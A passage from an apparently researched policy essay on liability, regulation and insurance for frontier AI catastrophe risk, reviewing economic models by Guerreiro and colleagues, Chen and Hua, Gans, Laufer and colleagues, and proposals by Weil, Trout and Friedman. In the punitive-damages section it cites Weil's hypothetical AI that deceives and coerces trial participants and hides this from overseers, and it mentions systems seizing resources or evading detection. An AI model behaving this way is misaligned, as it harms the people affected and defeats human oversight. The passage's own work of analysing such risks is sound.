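Developers also differ in how cheaply they can reduce risk, and liability, unlike a uniform approved level, draws extra care from those that can provide it most cheaply. If k is 2, so that each dollar of care reduces risk twice as fast, the threshold for 1 in 1,000 falls to $500 billion. With an expected payout of $1.225 trillion, the developer then reduces its risk to 1 in 2,450 and recovers about two thirds of the gain it would otherwise forgo. If k is one half, the threshold is $2 trillion, which exceeds the expected payout, so liability adds nothing.

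Competition weakens the effect of liability on the companies closest to releasing something new. Much of a frontier developer's cost of care is delay, and Friedman argues that the advantages of being first to market may be enormous. If losing customers to rivals doubles the company's cost of care, the threshold for 1 in 1,000 rises from $1 trillion to $2 trillion. The rivals gain those customers, so much of this private cost is not a cost to society, and first-best care hardly changes.

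### Approved levels that go stale

A regulator has to turn an approved probability into required tests and safeguards. If those requirements stay the same while the systems become more dangerous, a developer can comply fully and still exceed the approved risk. Friedman gives the example of a rule that requires safety audits only for models above a certain size, which would miss equally dangerous smaller models built on a newer design.

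Suppose the government required $2.3 billion of care, which cut the illustrative developer's risk from 1% to 1 in 1,000. The developer's next system would carry an 8% risk without care, but the requirement stays at $2.3 billion. With that care, the risk is 1 in 125 and the expected harm is $80 billion a year. If the developer's expected payout is $250 billion, it would spend another $0.7 billion on care and cut the risk to 1 in 250, saving society about $39 billion a year. That is more than half of the possible gain from better care, even though the same liability added nothing when the requirement was up to date. An expected payout of $1.225 trillion would achieve 93% of the possible gain.

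This is a much stronger reason to keep developers liable than the quarter of $6.7 billion in the basic case. A regulator may need years to revise a rule, but whatever the rule requires, a developer that understands its own risk will keep it from rising above 1/(kL) because of the expected payout.

The developer does have to notice that the danger has grown and know how to respond. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic told investors its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Liability cannot make a company take a precaution that does not yet exist, but it can give the company a reason to postpone a release until one does.

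Liability also doesn't make the developer more careful when the possible catastrophe becomes larger but no more likely. If better models raise the possible harm from $10 trillion to $40 trillion, the first-best risk falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 40,000, so the government has to tighten the approved level itself.

### Harms after which no court could act

Anthropic also warns in its filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). After the worst of these events, there would be no court to award damages and perhaps no one to receive them. The chance of having to pay would then be zero, however rich the company or strict the law.

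The owners would lose everything too, as in the last row of the table on losses without a lawsuit. That gives the developer in the table a reason to reduce the risk to 1 in 1,750, with or without liability. This incentive is far too weak for a harm that includes the deaths of most people, because the owners' $1.75 trillion loss is a tiny fraction of what is at stake. The people who run the company would also be risking their own lives, which may influence them more than the share price. But someone who expects a rival to build the same system anyway may think that holding back would make them little safer. Friedman quotes Elon Musk, the head of the AI company xAI, who described "dragging my feet" on AI and humanoid robots before deciding that they would arrive whether or not he took part.

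Liability can still reduce the risk of harms too large for a developer to pay for, because some of the precautions that prevent smaller accidents also prevent these. Where the precautions differ, liability encourages developers to prevent the smaller harm. If a developer had to choose between a safeguard against a $100 billion cyberattack and one against human extinction, only the first would save it from paying damages. An approved risk level that combines both events in a single probability allows this choice, because the developer can meet the limit by preventing more cyberattacks. The government would need to set a separate limit for harms that no court could deal with afterwards.

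## Economic models built for AI

In most of the older models of regulation and liability, a company knows how dangerous its activity is and decides alone how careful to be. Frontier AI often breaks both assumptions. A developer may not learn how dangerous a system is until people use it. Other companies also build products on the system, and criminals can use it. Since 2023, economists and computer scientists have written models that include some of these features. Their conclusions differ on how much liability adds once a regulator has stepped in.

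### A trial first, then liability

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a single developer that chooses how novel to make its system. A more novel system is worth more to its users, but the harm it does to everyone else is harder to predict. The developer can release the system to everyone at once or try it on a small group first. The trial reveals the harm exactly, and the developer then sells the system widely or withdraws it.

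Let u be the value of the system and φ² the harm it does to each person, measured on the same scale. With N people besides the developer, society wants the system released only if φ² is at most u/(N + 1). The developer counts only the harm to itself, so it releases whenever φ² is at most u. In a country of a million people, the developer would tolerate about a million times more harm per person than society would.

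A government could require a trial and refuse any system that turned out to do more harm than good. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that the developer would still build systems that are too novel. Suppose it can build a cautious system that earns $8 billion and harms nobody, or a bold one that would earn $20 billion if approved. A trial of the bold system is equally likely to show $19 billion of harm, in which case the regulator approves it, or $100 billion, in which case the regulator refuses it. The developer builds the bold system because it expects to earn $10 billion from it. After subtracting the harm, society expects to gain only $0.5 billion from the bold system, compared with $8 billion from the cautious one.

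If the developer must also pay for the harm, it too expects only $0.5 billion from the bold system, so it builds the cautious one. Approval prevents the $100 billion harm, but only liability makes the developer count the $19 billion harm that the regulator would allow.

In this model, full liability would produce the best outcome without any regulation. But developers may be unable to pay, so Guerreiro and colleagues also consider damages capped at the developer's revenue in each period. The cap badly distorts the developer's decision to release a system before a trial, but not after one. Suppose a system would earn $10 billion and has a 10% chance of doing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $1 billion in damages, so it releases the system at once. If it has to run a trial first, it learns whether the system would cause the harm.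 If so, it has no reason to sell, because it would lose all its revenue in damages. Otherwise, it sells the system and owes nothing.

Mandatory trials combined with capped liability therefore come close to the best outcome without requiring developers to get permission to release. Trials delay some systems that were safe enough to release immediately, but this matters little if the trials are short. Trials can even make it worth building more novel systems than an unregulated developer would, since society can withdraw the ones that turn out badly.

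### Developers who think the risk is low

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) give different advice in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a later version of the same paper. They recommend that the regulator limit how many people can use a risky system during a trial, and then either approve it or order the developer to withdraw it. This policy does not include liability.

The main reason is disagreement about the risk. In the new version, developers honestly believe that their systems are less dangerous than society thinks. If a developer must pay for harm after it happens, it compares its revenue with the damages it expects, and an optimist expects too little. For each user, its expected gain exceeds society's by

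(N + χ) × (harm society expects − harm the developer expects),

where χ is 1 if the developer suffers from the harm like everyone else and 0 if it does not. If the two sides agree, the gap is zero and liability produces the best outcome. A developer that expects no harm at all releases every system, however high the damages would be.

A developer that underestimates its risk takes too little care even if it can pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose the illustrative developer could pay for the whole $10 trillion catastrophe and was certain to be sued, but believed its risk was a tenth of the true figure. It would take the same care as a developer that expected to pay $1 trillion, spending $2.3 billion a year instead of $4.6 billion and leaving a risk of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. In general, a developer that believes its risk is a fraction b of the true one behaves as if its expected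 payout were b times as large.

If a developer even slightly underestimates its risk, liability may not lead it to reduce that risk below the approved level. The developer with an expected payout of $1.225 trillion reduced its risk from the approved 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,225. If it underestimated its risk by a fifth, it would stay at 1 in 1,000.

A court could offset tenfold optimism with tenfold damages, but only if it knew how optimistic the developer was. Charging developers in advance for the harm the regulator expects solves most of the problem, because the charge doesn't depend on the developer's beliefs. But an optimistic developer still expects its trial to end in approval, so it values the trial more than society does and wants to include too many people. Guerreiro and colleagues derive a tax that corrects for this, but the regulator would have to know the developer's beliefs to calculate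 it. Developers would have a reason to exaggerate their worries, because the tax is lower for pessimists.

A ceiling on the number of users avoids this difficulty. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as society, so each wants a trial at least as large as the best one, and the ceiling stops them all at the same number. Under a tax per user, the most optimistic developers would still run larger trials than the others. The regulator could instead confiscate the revenue from any trial of the wrong size, but that would effectively be a ceiling.

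The evidence on whether developers are optimists is mixed. Guerreiro and colleagues note that AI pioneers disagree about the dangers. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about them, while Yann LeCun, then at Meta, called such fears overblown. They also quote Sam Altman of OpenAI, who accepts that the risks are real but thinks companies can deal with them properly only by releasing products and learning from the results. Competition is a further reason to expect optimism, because if several companies could release similar systems, the least worried will probably release first. A model with one developer cannot show this effect. Anthropic's warnings to investors about human extinction are some evidence against developer optimism, though lawyers have good reasons to put every conceivable risk in a share prospectus.

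The policy also depends on being able to withdraw a system. In June 2026, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, the American government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models. The company could not check nationalities in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone. Soon afterwards Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released a model called Kimi K3 and published its weights (the numbers needed to run a copy), which nobody can recall. If a release is irreversible, the only choices left in the economic model are to permit it or forbid it at the start. A developer could still run a closed trial before publishing the weights, and requiring one seems the obvious step.

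### What changed between the two versions

In an appendix to the 2026 version, Guerreiro and colleagues set the disagreement aside and again cap what a developer can pay at its revenue. Liability now fails both before and after the trial, because the trial no longer reveals everything. It may produce no information, and even a successful trial leaves some doubt about the harm.

Suppose the system with $10 billion in revenue has done well in its trial, but a 2% chance remains that it will do $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $20 billion, so society should not release it. A developer who is liable only after harm occurs expects to pay 2% of the $10 billion cap, or $200 million, and so releases the system. If the government instead charges for the expected harm in advance, the cap reduces the charge from $20 billion to $10 billion. That still takes all the revenue, so the developer has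 no reason to sell. The cap matters much less when it applies to the expected harm than when it applies to a rare and enormous harm that has already happened.

Charges in advance still lead the developer to enrol too many users during the trial, because once the charge has taken all the trial's revenue, adding more users costs the developer little or nothing. The ceiling followed by approval or withdrawal works equally well with or without the cap.

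A real developer could lose its whole market value, which is much more than a year's revenue, but the same reasoning applies to any harm far greater than it could pay for. The 2023 result fits harms that appear quickly and often, such as bad medical advice, much better than it fits catastrophes, because no trial could show that a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe had been eliminated.

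| | 2023 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's choices | Novelty, trial or full release, withdrawal | Size of the trial, withdrawal |
| What a trial reveals | The exact harm | Some information, with doubt remaining |
| Beliefs about the risk | Everyone agrees | Developers are more optimistic than society |
| Recommended policy | Mandatory trial plus liability | Limited trial, then approval or withdrawal |

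In the 2023 version, liability was needed because approval alone left developers free to build systems that were too bold. The 2026 version doesn't refute this argument but leaves it out, because the model starts with a system the developer has already designed and liability can no longer influence the design.

The argument can also hold when the developer underestimates the harm. Suppose the developer choosing between the cautious and the bold system expected only a quarter of the $19 billion harm, but still thought the regulator would refuse the bold system half the time. With liability, it would expect $7.6 billion from the bold system, so it would still choose the cautious one, which would bring it $8 billion. The 2026 version makes a strong case for trials and approval, but a much weaker one for dropping liability once they are in place.

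Guerreiro and colleagues say that the best policy depends on which problem is worst. Liability does well where developers know far more than regulators and the two mostly agree about the danger. Trials and approval do better where developers and regulators disagree, where harm is hard to trace, or where developers cannot pay for the harm they cause. Financial regulators use supervised trials of this kind, called regulatory sandboxes. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced them in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have adopted the approach.

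### Charging more than the harm

Developers also decide how much a system may do without a person checking it. In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua study this choice for products such as self-driving vehicles, where either the human or the AI can cause an accident that hurts a third party. The AI also creates a risk of harm so extreme that full liability for it is impractical. In the version that *The Economic Journal* published in 2026, they find that making the company pay damages greater than the actual harm from ordinary accidents can reduce excessive autonomy. This can benefit society even if the company then does less safety research.

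Suppose, for example, that letting an AI agent do one more kind of task without a human check would earn its developer $5 million. It would also add $2 million of expected harm from ordinary mistakes and $4 million from a possible catastrophe, for which the developer would pay nothing. Removing the check would therefore leave society $1 million worse off. A developer that pays only for the ordinary harm would still gain $3 million, so it would remove the check. If courts tripled the damages for ordinary mistakes, the developer's expected damages would be $6 million, more than it would earn, so it would keep the check.

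Tripling the damages works because a single decision affects both risks. It also works for research that makes the system safer overall. If research halved both kinds of harm from a task with these risks, society would save $3 million, and so would a developer paying triple damages. But research that halved only the catastrophic harm would be worth $2 million to society and nothing to the developer, whatever the multiple. Worse, the developer would pay up to $3 million for research that halved only the harm from ordinary mistakes, even though society would gain just $1 million.

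A filter against questions about dangerous viruses has the same problem. Chen and Hua conclude that liability cannot make research on extreme risk fully efficient, and that regulation limiting the risk directly can do better.

Two practical problems limit the first half of their advice. A legislature would have to authorise the higher charge, or courts would have to award punitive damages much more freely than they do. Setting the right multiple would also require knowing how large the catastrophic risk is compared with the ordinary one. The multiple in the example is three because the catastrophic harm is twice the ordinary harm. If it were ten times as large, the multiple would be eleven, and specialists disagree about catastrophic risks by more than the difference between these two cases.

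### Early access for defenders

An AI system that finds software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld such a system, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. Kutler and Weldon (2026) report that Anthropic gave access to partners including Amazon Web Services and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The programme, Project Glasswing, let them look for flaws before attackers had the same tool.

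In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) analyses how a head start of this kind should affect liability. In the model, a bank and an attacker both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, while the attacker needs only one flaw to break in. Liability falls on the bank, which works harder at repairs when it has to pay for more of the harm.

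In Shavell's model, more liability is better until a company expects to pay for the whole harm. Gans finds that partial liability can be better, because the attacker reacts. Suppose moving from half to full liability makes the bank spend another $10 million on fixing security flaws, which would prevent $15 million of expected harm if the attacker didn't react. An attacker who knows the flaws are disappearing will hurry to use one before it is fixed. If the extra repairs then prevent only $8 million of harm, they are not worth their cost, and half liability is the better rule.

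While the bank has early access, the attacker does not yet have the tool and so cannot hurry. More of the bank's work is then useful, so liability should be at least as high when the head start is longer. In the main case Gans examines, where the bank is not very exposed to begin with, full liability is best if the head start is long enough. But everyone else has to wait for the system, so if wide access is valuable, the best policy may be a shorter head start with weaker liability. When AI makes both sides better at finding flaws, early access is worthwhile in more situations, though the best head start is not necessarily longer.

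Project Glasswing gave its members a head start of about nine weeks. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, Anthropic released a public version of the tool on June 9 with safeguards that restrict its riskiest functions, so even then attackers did not get the full tool. But many defenders had no head start. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports that other firms and independent researchers had to rely on public AI models that were considerably weaker at finding flaws. By Gans's reasoning, a large bank that spent nine weeks with the tool should face higher liability for a later breach than a small bank that never had it. A court applying negligence could come close to this result by asking what each bank did with the tools available to it.

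Guerreiro and colleagues cite the same programme as a trial, which would make its purpose to learn how dangerous the system is. For Gans, the purpose of early access is to repair software. A restricted release can do both, but the best length for each may differ, because a trial can end once it has produced enough information, while repairs might take months longer.

### Weak rules on downstream companies

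Making the bank liable leaves open what the AI developer should do, and a duty on one company can change how another behaves. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, shows how such a duty can backfire. It models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use, such as in hospitals. The developer adds some safety first, and the specialist then adds more. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

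In their simplest example, each unit of safety in the finished product brings in one unit of revenue, and a company that adds s units of safety pays s². If the two companies split the revenue equally and there is no legal minimum, each adds 0.25 units, so the product has 0.5 units of safety. The other rows of the table show what happens under different legal minimums.

| Minimum safety required | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
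|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49, specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.38, specialist only | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe, by as much as a quarter. A minimum of 0.49 is below the product's existing safety level, but it lets the developer leave all the safety work to the specialist. Without the rule, if the developer added nothing, the specialist would bring the product up to only 0.25. With the rule, the specialist has to bring it up to 0.49 by itself or leave the market. The developer then gives up a little revenue but saves the entire cost of its own safety work.

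Laufer and colleagues prove that there is always a weak minimum with this effect, however the companies divide the revenue, as long as both get a share and costs rise with the square of the safety added. A minimum above the unregulated level cannot reduce safety, and a later version of the paper adds that regulating the developer alone does not reduce it either. Rules on both companies can double safety and raise both companies' profits, as the last row shows. Each company would gain if both added more safety, but neither can trust the other to keep a promise to do so unless the law enforces it. This may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

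The model contains no liability, but it is easy to add. Suppose each unit of final safety also saves the developer 0.2 in expected damages. Without a minimum, the developer would add 0.35 and the product's safety would reach 0.6. With a minimum of 0.49 on the specialist, the developer still prefers to add nothing and safety stays at 0.49, so the weak rule cancels the effect of liability. If each unit saved the developer 0.5 in expected damages, as much as its share of the revenue, it would add 0.5 and safety would reach 0.75 despite the rule. Liability can therefore offset the harm from a weak downstream rule, but only if it is strong enough.

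The model treats safety as a single quantity that either company can supply. But Laufer points out in Fast Company Middle East that a firm that makes hospital software cannot easily find flaws it inherited from the underlying system. If the developer left such flaws in, the firm might meet every requirement a regulator could check and still sell a dangerous product. Laufer also cautions that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law. The European Union's AI Act, for example, is not a purely downstream rule, because it puts requirements on both general-purpose developers and the companies that build on their systems.

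### Why the models reach different answers

None of these models gives a reason to rely on liability alone for a catastrophe whose damages the company could not pay. Their other conclusions depend largely on what they assume regulators and courts can do.

| Model | What the regulator can do | What courts can do |
|---|---|---|
| Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023 | Require a trial that reveals the harm | Measure harm and collect up to the developer's revenue |
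| Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026 | Judge the risk correctly, set the size of a trial, order withdrawal | Measure harm, though the recommended policy does not use them |
| Chen and Hua | Limit extreme risk directly | Charge more than the harm for ordinary losses |
| Gans | Decide how long defenders have early access | Make the bank pay a chosen share of the harm |
| Laufer and colleagues | Measure safety and enforce a minimum on each company | Nothing, as the model has no courts |

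Liability adds the least when the regulator controls every choice that matters. In the 2026 model of Guerreiro and colleagues, the only choice is how many people use a finished system, and the regulator sets that number. In the other models with liability, companies also choose how novel a system to build, how much it does unchecked, what research to fund or how hard to search for flaws. A real regulator could count users fairly easily, but would find it much harder to tell whether a laboratory had chosen the right research project years earlier.

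The 2026 model also measures everyone's welfare using the regulator's beliefs, so the regulator cannot be wrong about the risk. Suppose again that the illustrative developer can pay for the whole catastrophe and is certain to be sued. If it underestimates its risk tenfold, the combined cost of care and expected harm under liability alone is $12.3 billion a year, compared with a minimum of $5.6 billion. If the regulator makes the same mistake and requires the care it believes to be right, the combined cost under regulation alone is also $12.3 billion.

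With both in force, the developer spends the larger of the two amounts, so the cost falls to $5.6 billion if one side is right and the other underestimates the risk. If either side overestimates the risk, that estimate also determines spending, but the mistake costs less than an underestimate in this example. A tenfold overestimate raises the cost to only $7.0 billion.

When the developer cannot pay full damages, this protection depends on which party is too optimistic. A regulator that judges the danger accurately can still correct an optimistic developer, whatever the developer owns. But if the regulator is too optimistic, and the developer judges the danger accurately but expects to pay only $1.225 trillion, the cost falls only from $12.3 billion to $10.7 billion.

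## Making liability reach harms larger than the company

Even a developer that judges its risk correctly takes too little care if it can pay for only part of the harm. The illustrative developer expects to pay $250 billion for a $10 trillion catastrophe. Liability would push its risk below an approved level of 1 in 1,000 only if it expected to pay more than $1 trillion. To close this gap, lawyers and economists have proposed making more money available to victims or making the developer pay for the risk itself, before any harm occurs.

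### Punitive damages after a smaller accident

Weil proposes that courts make developers pay for risking a catastrophe before one happens. Developers would be strictly liable for the harm their systems do. If a system caused an accident that its developer could pay for, and the way it happened suggested that the outcome could easily have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages based on the expected harm from the worse outcome.

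In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, with an average harm of $1 trillion. The expected harm is therefore $2 billion. Divided among the hundred participants, this gives each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

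The example leaves out how likely the smaller accident was. If its chance was one in ten, the developer expected to pay only $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk, so the award should have been ten times larger. Weil, in his interview with Filan, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, describes spreading the expected catastrophic harm across the accidents that a company can pay for, which would account for how likely those accidents are.

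How well the remedy works therefore depends on how many such accidents there are for every catastrophe. Suppose the illustrative developer can pay at most $250 billion after any one accident, victims always sue, and care reduces both kinds of accident at the same rate. If there are 100 payable accidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages of $97.5 billion after each of them, plus $250 billion after the catastrophe, add up to the full $10 trillion. The developer then takes first-best care, even though it could never pay for the catastrophe in full. If payable accidents are rarer, each award has to be larger, and if they are rare enough, the developer cannot pay it.

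| Payable accidents per catastrophe | Most the developer can expect to pay per catastrophe | Annual risk it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| None | $250 billion | 1 in 250 |
| 3 | $1 trillion | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 | $2.75 trillion | 1 in 2,750 |
| 39 or more | $10 trillion | 1 in 10,000 |

With an approved risk of 1 in 1,000, punitive damages reduce the risk further only if there are more than three payable accidents per catastrophe. Weil accepts that his remedy works badly if companies expect few such warnings. He notes that the accidents need not happen, because companies change their behaviour if they expect to pay. He also thinks warnings are likely, for example from a system that tries to seize resources and fails. Nobody knows the ratio of payable accidents to catastrophes, though, and it could be lowest for the most capable systems, which would be better at avoiding detection until they could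 do great harm.

A developer might also prevent the smaller accidents without making the catastrophe less likely. Suppose that for $5 million it could add a check on recruitment that stops accidents like the one in the clinical trial. For $50 million, it could train the system not to deceive anyone, which would also reduce the catastrophic risk. The developer buys the cheaper check because that is enough to avoid the punitive damages. Weil replies that courts should award more where measures against the smaller accident would also reduce the uninsurable risk, and less where they would not. This weakens the incentive to suppress warning signs. But in this example the court would award little, because the cheaper check does not reduce the catastrophic risk, and the developer would still have no reason to spend the $50 million.

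Courts would also have to estimate a risk that never materialised. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly. He argues that regulators have a harder task than juries, because they must make the estimate before they can learn from how the system failed, and must also know which precautions would help. These are good replies, but his further claim that juries only have to be right on average fails when an award can be more than the company can pay. Suppose the right award is $200 billion, and juries are equally likely to award nothing or $400 billion. The average award is right, but a company that can pay at most $250 billion expects to pay only $125 billion.

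The economist Robin Hanson would give juries less discretion. Under his formula, punitive damages rise with the number of items an accident matches on a checklist of ways that AI could kill everyone. Weil objects that many of the items are matters of degree and that Hanson has no good reason to weight them equally. Weil would accept a fixed formula written into a statute if researchers could find one whose inputs juries could estimate.

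Weil considers strict liability a modest change to the law, since courts could add AI development to the existing list of abnormally dangerous activities. Punitive damages would require a much bigger change. Courts would have to drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court would have to accept awards far above compensatory damages (200 times as large in the clinical trial). Courts have not adopted even Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell's simpler argument that damages should rise to make up for injurers who escape liability. Weil therefore expects more from legislatures, which could also announce the rule before the first accident.

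### Minimum assets and compulsory insurance

A government could instead require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets before taking the risk. If those assets would survive the catastrophe and victims could reach them, a minimum of $1 trillion would lead the illustrative developer to accept a risk of 1 in 1,000. Getting the developer to take first-best care would require a minimum of $10 trillion. No company has that much, so this minimum would amount to a ban. Shavell's 2005 article on minimum assets and compulsory insurance adds that a minimum can keep out companies whose activities are worth the risk.

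With compulsory insurance, the company pays a premium each year, before any harm occurs, and the insurer pays the victims. The effect on care depends on what the insurer can observe. If the insurer observes the illustrative developer's care and charges a fair price for $250 billion of cover, each dollar of care lowers the premium by as much as it would have lowered the developer's own expected damages, so the developer takes the same care as before. If the premium is the same whatever the developer does, the developer has no financial reason to take care, and its risk rises from 1 in 250 to 1 in 100. Enforcing an approved risk level of 1 in 1,000 would prevent that rise. But with such a premium, a richer developer that had gone beyond the approved level because of liability would reduce its care to that level.

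A minimum-asset rule avoids this problem, because the company's own money stays at risk. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, economic theory does not settle which tool is better. Minimum assets may work better when a company mainly controls how likely an accident is, and compulsory insurance when it mainly controls how bad the accident would be.

Insurers also have limits on what they can pay, so one that promised $10 trillion would be as judgment-proof as the illustrative developer. Weil told Filan that policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. If the developer had to buy that much cover on top of its own $250 billion, at a premium that reflected how careful it was, its risk would fall only from 1 in 250 to 1 in 260.

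### What insurers could do besides pay

Cristian Trout, who wrote *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* and works for a company that insures AI, nevertheless proposes compulsory cover of about $2 billion or more for each of the few frontier developers. That is far too little for the size of the payout to change how careful the illustrative developer is. The case for the proposal therefore depends on insurers inspecting their customers, refusing cover until a customer adopts a safeguard, and paying for safety research that no single developer could keep from its rivals. An insurer with $2 billion at stake may also be less optimistic about the risk than the developer's founders are.

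Trout argues that insurers do this well only under certain conditions. They work hardest to prevent losses when they write a few large policies against catastrophes, specialise in one industry, and have no competitors that could profit from their research. The law should also make liability strict, or at least clear. Otherwise an insurer may find it cheaper to help its customers avoid blame than to prevent harm, as some cyber insurers have done. Insurers do worse when harm appears decades later, when criminals cause it, or when the technology changes quickly. Crime and fast-changing technology account for much of the risk from AI, so AI only partly meets the conditions.

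A badly designed requirement could achieve almost nothing. If the government required only about $100 million of cover and let insurers exclude catastrophes, insurers would do so. They would probably also compete on price and wait to learn about the risk from accidents. The largest developers would buy their cover from captives, insurance companies that they own. A captive puts no outsider's money at risk and is unlikely to question its parent's plans. Trout would therefore bar captives and name the catastrophes that policies must cover.

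Insurers might then refuse to sell. Trout expects, based on conversations with people in the industry, that a few large insurers would offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the policy limit. He expects the market to fail much above $500 million. He proposes encouraging the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threatening to make existing insurers underwrite the risk jointly if the developers do not. At 10% of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, which the largest developers could afford.

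Insurers have sometimes judged rare disasters better than governments. A 1981 study worked out from nuclear insurers' premiums that they expected a serious reactor accident about once in 400 reactor-years, while the government's estimate was once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers closer to the truth. But insurers failed to foresee the attacks of September 11, 2001. Afterwards many excluded terrorism from their policies, and the price of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Trout concludes that insurers are fairly good at pricing dangers they have thought about and ruinously wrong about those they have not. Frontier AI probably involves both kinds of danger.

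Even where insurers recognise the danger, they may be unable to tell a careful developer from a careless one. They could still base premiums on things that are easy to check, such as how many customers a developer has and in which industries. Such premiums would discourage developers from releasing their systems too widely, but would not reward them for making those systems safer.

Insurers have been moving in the opposite direction from Trout's proposal. He reports that they already appear to be excluding AI from their general policies and may sell cover for it separately. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, notes that major insurers are testing policies for losses from chatbots' factual errors. Unlike catastrophes, such errors happen often enough and cost little enough for insurers to learn from them.

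Wider liability could also make insurance more expensive for the people it is meant to protect. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) notes that many victims already have their own insurance, such as health insurance. Suppose a patient's health insurer would pay a $100,000 hospital bill after an AI system gave dangerous advice. If the developer is strictly liable, its liability insurance covers the same injury, and customers pay for that coverage through higher prices. Geistfeld argues that strict liability could leave customers worse off even if it made AI safer, because the extra insurance might cost more than the added safety is worth.

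This is a serious objection to strict liability for ordinary injuries, especially where a negligence rule would produce nearly as much care. It is weaker for catastrophes, because a disaster large enough to bankrupt a developer could also overwhelm the victims' insurers.

Weil would use insurance to decide whether a developer may release a system. A regulator would estimate the worst harm the system could do and require that much cover, rather than granting or refusing a licence itself. The developer could go ahead if an insurer sold it an affordable policy or its investors put up enough money to cover the risk. This seems workable for a system that could do $5 billion of harm. Nobody could supply cover for $10 trillion, so the regulator would have to forbid the release or accept a much smaller policy. Accepting the smaller policy would again leave the regulator to decide how much risk to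 allow.

### Making rivals share the bill

Another proposal, from Friedman, would require other frontier developers to cover the remainder if one caused a catastrophe it could not fully pay for. He bases it on the state guaranty associations that pay claims when an insurance company fails. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from factors such as its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue.

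This would give victims more money, but it would not directly raise what the company that causes the accident stands to lose. Suppose there are five companies like the illustrative developer, each with $250 billion to lose. A catastrophe at any one of them would now cost the group $1.25 trillion. But each company still has only its own $250 billion at stake, so it still accepts a risk of 1 in 250 unless the others make it take more care.

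The others would have good reason to try. If all five accept a risk of 1 in 250, each spends $0.9 billion a year on care and expects to pay $5 billion a year for catastrophes across the group. If they could agree to act like a single company with $1.25 trillion at stake, each would reduce its risk to 1 in 1,250. Each would then spend $2.5 billion a year on care and expect to pay $1 billion for catastrophes, saving about $2.4 billion a year.

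Once a regulator has approved a risk level, rivals in a pool have much more reason to help enforce it than to go beyond it. If all five companies are already held to 1 in 1,000, agreeing to reach 1 in 1,250 would save each of them only about $27 million a year, which the cost of inspecting rivals could easily use up. But if one of the five secretly let its risk rise to 1 in 250, each of the others would expect to pay another $750 million a year.

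Friedman points out that large American law firms already insure one another through mutuals, even though they compete for clients. But a law firm's partners can probably judge another firm's habits more easily than an AI developer can judge a rival's unreleased system. Inspectors would need access to valuable secrets, and each company would prefer to let the others pay for the inspections. Rivals could also use a safety agreement to delay a competitor's better product. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would survive antitrust law but suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. The exemption would need narrow limits.

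A company might take more risks if it expected others to share the cost. To prevent this, Friedman would make the others pay only after the responsible company had nothing left. He acknowledges that the company's failure could interrupt important safety work or let a less scrupulous company buy its staff and systems. One alternative is to keep the company operating and treat the others' payments as loans.

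The formula for dividing the bill is also weak because it uses computing power and revenue, which measure a company's size better than its care. A developer that doubled its spending on safety would still owe the same share. A catastrophe at one AI company would probably reduce the value of all of them, so the pool would shrink when victims needed it most. If each of the five companies lost half its assets, the pool would fall from $1.25 trillion to $625 billion. A national pool also could not easily collect from foreign developers, although Tran expects harm from AI to cross borders routinely.

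### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could supply some of the money that insurers will not. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes bonds like those that cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate fund, and the developer pays them for taking the risk. If a defined disaster occurs, the fund pays out and the investors lose some or all of their money. Because the money is already in the fund, victims do not depend on the developer or an insurer staying solvent.

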